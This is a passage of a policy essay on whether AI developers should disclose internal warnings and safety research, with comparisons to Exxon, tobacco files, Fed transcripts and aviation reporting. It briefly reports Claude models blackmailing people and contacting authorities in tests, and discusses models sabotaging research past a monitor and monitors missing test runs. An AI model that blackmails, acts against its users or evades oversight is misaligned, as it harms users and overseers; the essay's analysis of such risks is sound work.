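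Publishing can hurt a developer more than staying silent. Another commenter recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that its Claude models had, in tests, blackmailed people and contacted the authorities about users. The commenter thought Anthropic was being punished for openness. Someone else replied that Anthropic had seemed to present contacting the authorities as a feature it wanted, although the system card described such behaviour as a concerning extreme. Either way, a rival's communications staff might reasonably have decided that not publishing similar results was safer.

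Finally, the audience may disagree about what counts as good news. If a developer finds that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks, investors may be delighted and legislators alarmed. The developer's silence could then mean several things. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018), a post about companies that are unsure what their audience wants, cites a study of restaurants' hygiene ratings. Fairly good restaurants disclosed their ratings to stand out from worse ones, but the very best did not.

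So an AI developer's silence doesn't always mean the worst, but it can be informative, particularly when a company stops publishing something it used to publish. One argument for compulsory risk reports is that, with a fixed schedule, outsiders would at least know when to expect the evidence.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists forecast

Outsiders can occasionally compare a company's internal files with its public statements, though often decades late. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked whether the forecasts in these files came true.

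They collected 32 internal documents written between 1977 and 2002, and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these 104 documents, seven internal memos and five published papers, contained temperature forecasts that they could test. There were 16 forecasts in total, 12 of which came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, mostly with academic colleagues.

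Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019, using two tests. The first compared the speed of warming. The second compared the amount of warming for a given increase in trapped heat, so that a forecast wouldn't fail merely because its author had misjudged future emissions. A forecast passed if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts only once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed the first test. The researchers therefore report that 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate.

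The company's scientists predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government models predicted an average of 0.19°C. The researchers calculated a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's forecasts averaged 67 per cent, and the academic and government forecasts averaged 69 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent for the speed of warming, depending on the scenario.

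Exxon's leaders gave the public a very different impression. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's scientists had forecast a difference of 1.3°C in 1982 and had circulated the forecast widely among managers in a briefing marked proprietary.

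Exxon's public relations stressed uncertainty, and a 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Its own scientists had been about as uncertain as independent researchers, with a margin of error of 21 per cent on their average forecast, against 16 per cent. That margin ruled out zero human-caused warming. Their median estimate of when the human effect would become detectable was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced that scientists had detected it. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties limited any objective judgement of the human role.

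The researchers are not neutral, since two have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund as well as Harvard. Still, the internal documents are in public archives, so anyone who doubts the calculations can repeat them. A more serious limitation is that the researchers could study only the files that had become public. If other memos contained much less accurate forecasts, the company's scientists would look less skilful.

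The public benefit of publishing Exxon's memos in 1982 is less clear. The company's forecasts were about as good as those of university scientists, and its scientists published some of their own in journals. The earliest memo would have led outsiders to expect too much warming, and nobody could have known then that the later forecasts were good. People would mainly have learned about Exxon. A legislator who heard Raymond deride climate models in 1999 could have asked him why his staff had relied on them for 20 years.

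### What the cigarette makers' files contained

The tobacco industry's files are much larger, and most became public through lawsuits. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received several thousand pages that a paralegal had copied from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry then forced the companies to hand over millions more. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states and agreed to put the documents from these cases online. The university's archive now holds more than 14 million documents.

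Glantz and his colleagues analyzed the Brown & Williamson papers in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1995. They found that by the early 1960s the company and its parent had evidence from their own research that smoking caused cancer. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. Yet in 1994 its chief executive and six other tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler drew on the industry's files in ruling that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

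Publication would have taught outsiders more in the tobacco case than in Exxon's. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the secret research on cancer was not far ahead of public knowledge. But the Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988, 25 years after the company's lawyer had done so privately.

The size of the archive also matters. A newspaper with two leaked e-mails can't tell whether they are typical, but a researcher with millions of documents can also read the routine ones and find out how often scientists raised a concern and what managers usually did about it. Even this archive has gaps, since the companies' lawyers fought to keep many documents confidential.

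### Denying a danger and announcing one

The comparison with AI developers is limited because oil and cigarette companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas the leaders of AI companies often say that theirs could be. Senior staff have said so too, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. A secret memo saying that advanced AI might be catastrophic would do little to embarrass a company whose leaders say the same in interviews.

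A memo about a specific failure would reveal more than a general warning. The statement "AI could be catastrophic" applies to every developer and carries little risk for the speaker. A company that wrote "Our monitor missed 300 test runs last month, and we are carrying on" could lose customers or face an investigation if the memo were published. A developer can therefore be frank about the general danger and secretive about its own lapses. People who take that frankness as a sign that nothing is hidden are mistaken. Critics of cigarette makers could not make this mistake, because those companies were not frank about the general danger of smoking.

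Internal files could also show that AI companies exaggerate the risks. If managers' private forecasts were much milder than their speeches, that would support the sceptics who see talk of extinction as advertising. People searching the oil and tobacco companies' files expected the private view to be worse than the public one, but people searching AI companies' files should be ready to find that it is either worse or milder.

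Another difference is that outside scientists can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Climate scientists didn't need Exxon's permission to measure the temperature of the atmosphere, and doctors could study smokers without help from cigarette makers. Exxon's secret forecasts had close public equivalents, but a developer's findings about a model that only its staff can use may not, so withholding those findings probably does the public more harm.

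On the other hand, outsiders might not have to wait 40 years to learn which forecasts were right. If a developer's staff predict in January that the next model will be able to find unknown software flaws, they may know by the summer whether they were right. A published series of such forecasts would soon help outsiders judge whose warnings to take seriously.

### Safety research that nobody publishes

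Developers also withhold ordinary research on making AI safer, much of which contains nothing scandalous. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the concern that some of this is "safety hoarding", or withholding important safety work for commercial advantage. A company might want to be the only one that can sell a reliable model, or to be ready for stricter laws before its rivals are. It might also have found a safety technique that is too expensive to use, and want to avoid questions about why it doesn't use it.

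Withholding research leads to duplicated work. If three companies each spend six months discovering that the same training method fails, two of them have wasted their time, and a university group may be about to start on it too. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat it by accident or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company has already answered it. If every outside group assumes this and no company has done the work, the question stays unanswered.

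The duplication has some benefits. As the author concedes, when a second team gets the same result by different means, everyone has more reason to believe it. An outside team will also usually publish its findings, which lets less careful companies use them. A company that has to build its own safety team may understand the methods better than one that copies them from a paper.

The published literature may also be skewed. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the author that policy papers were much harder to publish if they raised a problem without offering an answer. Suppose companies run 40 studies of a method for catching AI models sabotaging their work, and the method succeeds in 20 and fails in 20. If they publish 15 of the successes and five of the failures, a careful reader of every published paper will think the method works three times out of four. She could correct for this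 if she knew that 40 studies had been run, but the companies don't publish that number either.

Accounts from inside the companies differ on how freely researchers can publish. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extinction-level risks. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI when he commented, said that the company published most of its research on such risks, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Two researchers at Anthropic described having more freedom to publish, though one of them also said that not everything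 gets published.

Another former OpenAI employee, Calvin French-Owen, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should release more. He also said OpenAI did more safety work than people who read its critics might guess, much of it on everyday dangers such as hate speech and self-harm. If he is right, withholding this work has made some outsiders think worse of OpenAI than they should, so the withholding is hard to explain as a commercial strategy.

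Hoarding probably doesn't explain most of the missing research. Writing a good paper takes a long time, and a team under pressure may prefer to use its discovery and move on. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements to known methods, which researchers may not think are worth a paper. Developers also have reasons to withhold some results. A paper on how to defeat a released model's safeguards would help criminals, and a preliminary finding might cause a false alarm that makes people less inclined to believe later warnings. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn to misbehave if their training data includes papers describing misbehaviour.

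The evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge is firmer for makers of self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies don't share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one remarked on how many cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. In one respect, these companies have a stronger incentive to hoard than AI developers do, because passengers care a great deal whether their own car will crash.

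Nobody has yet done the equivalent study for AI. One proposal is to count how many safety papers each company publishes over time and compare that with its other research. A sharp fall in safety papers but not in other research would be suspicious, although it could also mean that the safety team had shrunk.

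## Which reasons for keeping internal communications confidential hold up?

A developer with nothing scandalous to hide may still want to keep its files private, and some of its reasons concern public safety as well as profit. These reasons differ in how much secrecy they can justify. A document may be dangerous to release now but harmless next year, or unsafe to post on the open web but safe to share with a dozen outside readers.

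### Candour and the Federal Reserve

People write less frankly when they expect strangers to read their messages. An engineer might tell a few colleagues, "I think our biology tests are worthless." If she expected a newspaper to print the message, she might write that some results would benefit from further review, and a busy manager might miss the point. Publication could therefore make the company less safe, because managers rely on the same messages to learn about problems.

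The best test of how confidentiality affects what people say comes from the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates by committee. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to future meetings. Economists can therefore compare what members said when they thought it was private with what they said once they expected publication.

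The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a version of this concern. They modelled a committee member who cares about his future career and compared his incentives to disagree in public and in private. Using a dataset built from the transcripts, they found that members became more reluctant to voice dissent after 1993. In a 2004 working paper with the same title, they reported this for opinions on both the current interest rate and which way policy should lean next.

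The economy also recovered in those years, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate the effect of publication from the effects of these other developments. They followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993, for four years before the change in publication policy and four years after it. They reasoned that newcomers had the most to gain or lose from publication, because outsiders had already formed opinions of the veterans. If publication affected how members behaved, newcomers' behavior should have changed more.

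They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, which they prepare to do weeks in advance. In the second, members respond to the chairman's interest rate proposal, so they have to improvise more.

| Change after 1993 | All members | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
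| Numbers quoted, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They quoted more figures and, in the economic discussion, raised a wider range of subjects. But in the policy discussion they engaged in less back-and-forth, made a few long statements, and covered a narrower range of subjects. Hansen and colleagues also estimate that newcomers became slightly more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan's proposal. This result is less certain, because they found no clear difference between the two groups when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had dissented.

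The researchers weighed the gain against the loss by measuring how often colleagues later took up subjects a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, who largely decided the policy. The researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the extra conformity. They don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and a colleague can take up a subject without having learned anything useful about it.

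Secrecy also made the Fed's members appear to agree far more than they did. Using the transcripts, Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) found a disagreement rate of around 30 per cent in discussions of the short-term interest rate, although members formally dissented in only 7.5 per cent of votes. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40 per cent of private conference votes and 9 per cent of official decisions. System cards that leave out staff objections can likewise make an AI developer's staff appear to agree more than they do.

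Delaying publication did not solve the problem of candour at the Fed, where members changed their behaviour even though nobody would read their words for five years. Five years is also a very long time in AI. The Bank of England's approach is more promising. Members of its rate-setting committee came to spend the first day of each meeting in free debate and the second reading out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues see little danger in this, since members do their thinking before the published part begins.

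An AI developer could draw the line in roughly the same place, publishing finished risk assessments and formal objections to them but keeping private the chat in which staff try out half-formed ideas. The researcher's two-page memo about unmonitored tests belongs with the formal objections, since she wrote it deliberately and attached evidence. The risk is that staff would stop writing formal objections and raise them by phone instead. Greenspan used to visit governors individually before meetings, but those visits probably don't explain the findings of Hansen and colleagues, who got stronger results when they left the governors out. The Fed follows a policy close to the US law on open meetings, which discourages members from settling matters beforehand, but no such law applies to informal conversations between engineers.

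It is also unclear how far the Fed's experience applies to AI developers. Committee members wanted to seem expert to outsiders. An employee with a warning may care more about what her manager thinks, and her manager will read the memo whether or not the company publishes it. Publication might even help some employees, because a manager who ignored a warning would have to explain why later.

### Secret names and public reports

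Aviation regulators addressed concerns about candour by hiding who wrote a report and publishing much of its contents. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system then existed for passing such details to other airlines.

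The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 when it started in 1976, and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the author with questions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff then return the strip with the author's name, remove anything else that could identify the author, and eventually destroy the original. They put the most useful anonymized reports into a database that anyone can search.

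A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from punishment. FAA inspectors may still find that she broke a rule, but they won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she broke it unintentionally, filed her report within ten days, and hadn't been found in violation by the FAA during the previous five years. The case also must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't kept confidential either, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

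These figures can't prove that confidentiality caused people to report. Air traffic has grown since 1976, reporting online is easier than mailing a form, and confidentiality was introduced together with the waiver of penalties. But pilots have no duty to send these reports, which often describe their own mistakes, and it is hard to imagine thousands of them publicly reporting every month under their own names.

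The system would need changes to work for AI. Removing a name protects a pilot because there are so many pilots. If only three people at a company know that a monitor failed, their managers can guess who reported it. An AI scheme might have to combine several incidents, or wait until more people knew about each one, before publishing. The risk of identification is a reason to withhold the name of the person who made the report, and sometimes to delay publishing it, but not to keep the hazard confidential.

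### Dangerous details

Some internal documents would help people do harm if published. Test logs may contain a model's working instructions for making a pathogen. A security review may show where a company stores its model weights and which protections don't work, and training notes could help a rival or a hostile government build a copy of the model. A company that wrongly judges a page safe to publish can't undo the mistake by deleting it later.

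A real case became public in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

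Withholding the method was clearly reasonable because publishing it would have given attackers a head start. Banks, hospitals and governments can't replace their encryption in a week, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish switching to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

The secrecy still harmed the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a serious danger to the encryption that guards sensitive data. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that secures their coins. Caputo, Pantazi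 and Kay write in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Reporters filled some of the gaps, though not always consistently. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the secret had been kept for months and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Without the documents, readers have to decide whether to believe anonymous officials or the NSA's denial.

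The companies' refusal to give dates is harder to justify than their refusal to give methods. An adversary might learn something from the dates about how hard the weaknesses were to find. But the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and outsiders can't check this without knowing when the companies found them. A trusted reviewer could confirm the time between discovery and reporting without publishing either date.

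Secrecy probably won't keep the weaknesses hidden for long, because two companies found them separately and a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing encryption strengthens it, and the companies cited her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The case for withholding the methods should weaken as organisations switch to the newer standards, but it won't disappear immediately, because somebody who records encrypted messages now could decrypt them years later.

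Anthropic had published other cryptographic results in full a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing them let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack in a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is only faster than earlier ones, so experts have to check the reasoning. A company that had completely broken a scheme might convince outsiders without revealing its method, for example by forging a signature for a key they had chosen.

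Most internal warnings contain much less dangerous material. From the researcher's memo, a thief or a misbehaving model with internet access would learn which tests nobody was watching. That is a good reason to keep the memo private, but only until the company closes the gap. Researchers who find flaws in other companies' software commonly do something similar, giving the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. The deadline matters because a company allowed to wait until every flaw is fixed might never publish.

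A company is justified in keeping instructions for making a pathogen secret indefinitely, because the danger can't be fixed with an update, as a software flaw can. But this justifies withholding only the instructions. The company can still reveal that its model produced them, how often, and what it did about it. Redaction takes skill because several details that look harmless may be dangerous in combination. The people best placed to notice this usually work for the company.

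Keeping a document from the public also doesn't protect it from theft. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023, and three years later outside researchers found another way in. A developer worried about dangerous documents should also limit who can read them inside the company.

### Trade secrets

A developer may spend billions of dollars learning which data, training methods and computer designs work best. Under US law, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner permanently loses that protection once the information is public. If companies had to publish their discoveries, rivals could copy them for almost nothing, and investors would have less reason to pay for research.

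This argument can also rest on safety rather than profits. If a careful company is ahead of a careless one, publishing the careful company's methods could help the careless one catch up. Even safety research can do this. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce answers they prefer. It also turned awkward text generators into popular chatbots and brought a great deal of money into the industry. A safety team can't always know in advance which of its papers will have that effect.

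Executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that this fear is justified. An employee might attach the full training recipe to a complaint about testing, out of carelessness or spite.

But a warning seldom depends on the details of how a model was built. The sentence "Our monitor missed 300 test runs last month" contains nothing a competitor could copy. A competitor's sales staff might use it, but information isn't a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. A reader of the researcher's memo needs to know how many runs went unmonitored and what is in the log excerpt, but not the model's size, its training data or the customer it was built for.

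Results that show a method failing are a harder case. Under US law, knowing what doesn't work can also be a trade secret, because it would save a competitor from wasting time on it. If a company finds that a popular technique for detecting deception in AI models fails, publishing the result gives up a small advantage, but other companies may stop relying on a broken safeguard. The public interest in publishing seems to me to far outweigh the lost advantage. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers, but it would have been absurd for United to withhold the location of the mountain from other airlines to gain an advantage.

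Delaying publication does more to address concerns about competition than concerns about candour, because rivals overtake many discoveries within months. It helps less with a training method that a company expects to use for years. It is unclear how much valuable research more open rules would expose, but the company can limit the loss by redacting methods or showing them only to reviewers who don't work for rivals. US law already gives employees some immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials when they report a suspected crime, so lawmakers have accepted that some people outside a company may see its trade secrets.

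### A message is not a finding

Internal communications can mislead people who lack the context to interpret them. For example, an engineer might write, "This model is trying to escape," and discover a few hours later that a faulty script had restarted it. Someone who received only the first message would lack the explanation her colleagues have. Even a careful study can mislead readers who don't know how its participants were chosen or what its shorthand means. The more documents a company releases, the easier it becomes for a critic to find a frightening sentence and leave out the correction.

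Facebook made this complaint in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported on research into teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who had said they already felt bad about their bodies.

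If 30 out of 100 girls in a survey feel bad about their bodies and a third of those 30 say Instagram makes it worse, that is ten girls, whereas a third of all the girls surveyed would be 33. Facebook also pointed out that the survey had covered 12 problems, and said that on the other 11, teenage girls who struggled with a problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse.

On 29 September, the day before a Senate hearing on the subject, Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own notes beside the slides. The notes corrected some headings and warned that the research could not show whether Instagram caused poor mental health. Readers could now judge the original claims against Facebook's objections.

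Some of the objections were fair, but they didn't always help Facebook. If asking teenagers how they feel can't show whether Instagram helps or harms them, the good results on the other 11 problems were no more reliable than the bad one. Facebook's own researchers wrote the misleading heading and presented it to colleagues. And Facebook published its notes only after the leak, when they looked like damage control. If it had released the same slides and notes a year earlier, fewer people would have suspected it of hiding something.

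In October, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised a more serious problem. He argued that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world teaches them that it is safer not to look. AI developers face the same temptation, since a company that never tests whether its model will blackmail people has no embarrassing result to publish. This is a good reason to require every developer to run and report certain tests, so that those who would test anyway aren't at a disadvantage. It is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a company that expects its results to leak also has a reason not to test.

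The risk of misreading justifies a short delay while someone adds the missing context. For an AI company's warning, that would include the reply, any later correction and a note on how staff obtained the result. The employee who wrote the warning should be able to add a note too, because the communications department may point out only its flaws.

### Lawyers and the written record

An internal warning can become evidence that a company knew about a danger. If a model later helps someone commit a crime, the victims' lawyers will want every message in which staff predicted it, and a jury may punish a company more severely for ignoring a known risk than for failing to notice one. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to advise staff to write less, avoid speculating and call instead.

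For years Google deleted many staff chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them, and it trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive messages. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he did not penalise it for the deletions. The case was about competition, not safety, but employees who have learned not to write about crushing competitors may also hesitate to write that a safeguard doesn't work.

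Companies can also have lawyers run a sensitive review. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and in 1981 the Supreme Court applied it to ordinary employees who talk to the company's lawyers in an internal investigation. A related rule protects documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The strongest argument for these protections is that a company investigates its mistakes more honestly when its opponents can't simply obtain the results.

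Privilege covers less than employees may suppose. It protects what the researcher told the lawyer about the unmonitored tests, but an opponent in a lawsuit can still ask her whether the tests were monitored. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion doesn't make it legal advice. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a large data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

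Privilege can also hinder outside review. A company that shows a privileged report to an outsider may lose the privilege, so its lawyers may advise against showing a third-party evaluator even a favorable report. One solution is to write two documents. The engineers record what happened and what they changed, and the lawyers separately advise on who might sue. The company can then share the engineers' record without losing privilege over the lawyers' advice.

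Of the five reasons, legal exposure gives the public the least cause to accept secrecy. People injured by a company need evidence of what it knew, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that make ignoring a warning expensive. But if every warning adds to the company's legal risk, the company will get fewer warnings in writing, and lawmakers can't solve that just by ordering it to publish the ones it has.

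Aviation regulators have limited the penalties for people and companies that report problems. FAA policy prohibits the agency from using reports to NASA's system for enforcement. The FAA also forgoes civil penalties when companies detect their own violations, disclose them promptly and act to prevent a repeat. Airlines run in-house reporting schemes, and an FAA circular quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights bars them from using any part of a written report to start disciplinary proceedings. An airline can still discipline a pilot if it has other evidence, so reporting a serious offence doesn't guarantee immunity.

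An AI regulator could offer a similar bargain for near misses and failed safeguards that a company reports and repairs quickly. It would need to exclude deliberate violations and cases in which people were hurt, or companies would report these just before a lawsuit to gain protection. This might justify keeping some reports out of court, but regulators would still read them, and the public could learn what had gone wrong.

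## Which disclosure rules have been proposed?

A disclosure rule must specify what a developer publishes, when, and who may redact it. Proposals from researchers and policy analysts range from publishing an argument that a model is safe to keeping a public record of nearly all AI research. Under most of them, the public would learn at most the substance of an internal warning.

### Publishing the safety case

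The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes, among other measures, that frontier developers publish their safety cases, with redactions to protect intellectual property. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote the plan together. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed that the public knew too little about what the companies were building.

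Scientists and the public would read these documents and send in criticism, but no official would need to approve them. Ball and Kokotajlo don't set a timetable or say who would check the redactions, so the developer would presumably decide both.

A developer might make this short safety case for a model it uses internally. The model could cause a catastrophe only by sabotaging research for months without anyone noticing. A monitor reads every action the model takes, and it caught 495 of the 500 acts of sabotage that staff staged. Months of sabotage would therefore almost certainly be detected.

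The researcher in the first section found that her company's monitor skipped many tests, so she has evidence that it does not read every action. If the people writing the safety case know about her memo, they have to fix the monitor or weaken the claim that it does, and the public sees only the corrected version. If the memo never reached them, they publish a false claim that outsiders cannot detect.

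Since no official can reject a safety case, a company could publish a poor one and carry on. Ball and Kokotajlo accept this partly because they think transparency has fewer downsides than other regulation and can win wider political support. Publication also lets an outside expert point to the step in the argument that fails, which is hard to do with a general assurance.

### Risk reports

Some advocates of more disclosure think a safety case is the wrong document to ask for. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, warns that a researcher who has to argue that a model is safe will start looking for reasons to believe it. The pressure to do so is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if she failed to make the case. Redwood also doubts that companies will write convincing safety cases for the worst risks. Most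 of the useful information would then be in the underlying evidence, which people can use even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

It therefore proposes that developers publish that evidence as a risk report. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, and mistakes that could cause more danger later if left uncorrected. It would include interviews with employees about the risks and about what future models might do, and would identify dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to give an overall level of risk.

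The researcher's memo fits this format well. Her monitoring gap is a mistake that could matter more later. An interviewer might ask her how serious she thinks it is. Readers would probably learn how many runs went unmonitored and that at least one employee wanted the tests stopped, though they might never see the memo.

Under a published policy, the company would redact from the report important trade secrets that have little bearing on risk, and perhaps also very dangerous information. If a cut hid something readers needed to judge the risk, the report would have to flag the cut. Outside reviewers would comment on the cuts, and ideally an outside team with an employee's access would write the report.

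Redwood takes seriously the objection that this asks too little of developers. On this view, a company that wants to build something dangerous should have to show that it is safe. If outsiders instead ask for evidence of danger, a company can avoid looking for any. The conclusion that "there's no compelling evidence for risks" also sounds like permission to go ahead, while "the AI companies can't argue for safety" sounds like a reason to pause.

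Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but it expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a badly argued document would move anyone to act. It proposes that companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it, and say so when they can no longer make a convincing one. This seems a reasonable compromise, but what the document is called may matter less than Redwood hopes. One reader commented that writers who are reluctant to discuss extreme dangers in a safety case may be just as reluctant in a risk report.

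Tying these documents to model releases also creates practical problems. Companies are usually in a hurry to release a model, so if a report must be ready first, the safety staff will be under pressure to finish it on time, whatever its quality. The timing also suggests that the danger begins at release. A quarterly report avoids these problems, but a dangerous model could appear and do harm between reports. Quarterly reporting works best when models improve gradually and a company's safeguards could cope with models somewhat stronger than the ones it has described.

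Redwood suggested starting with pilots in which companies would keep control of the information. One possible trigger for the full version was AI making algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster. That point may already have come. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of Claude, though not yet twice as fast.

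### What Anthropic has published

In 2025, Anthropic piloted a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It said it chose the title "risk report" because it was not claiming to have achieved any predetermined level of risk. In February 2026, it committed to publishing such reports regularly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication. Each report covers every released model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic decides between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

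For each danger it covers, Anthropic has to give the evidence, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It also has to disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. This particularly helps outsiders, who otherwise rarely learn whether a company did what it said it was doing.

The August 2026 report was 186 pages long. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk (the risk that its models act against its intentions in high-stakes situations) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also revealed an internal model, called only Model 2, that it did not intend to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),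 adds that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

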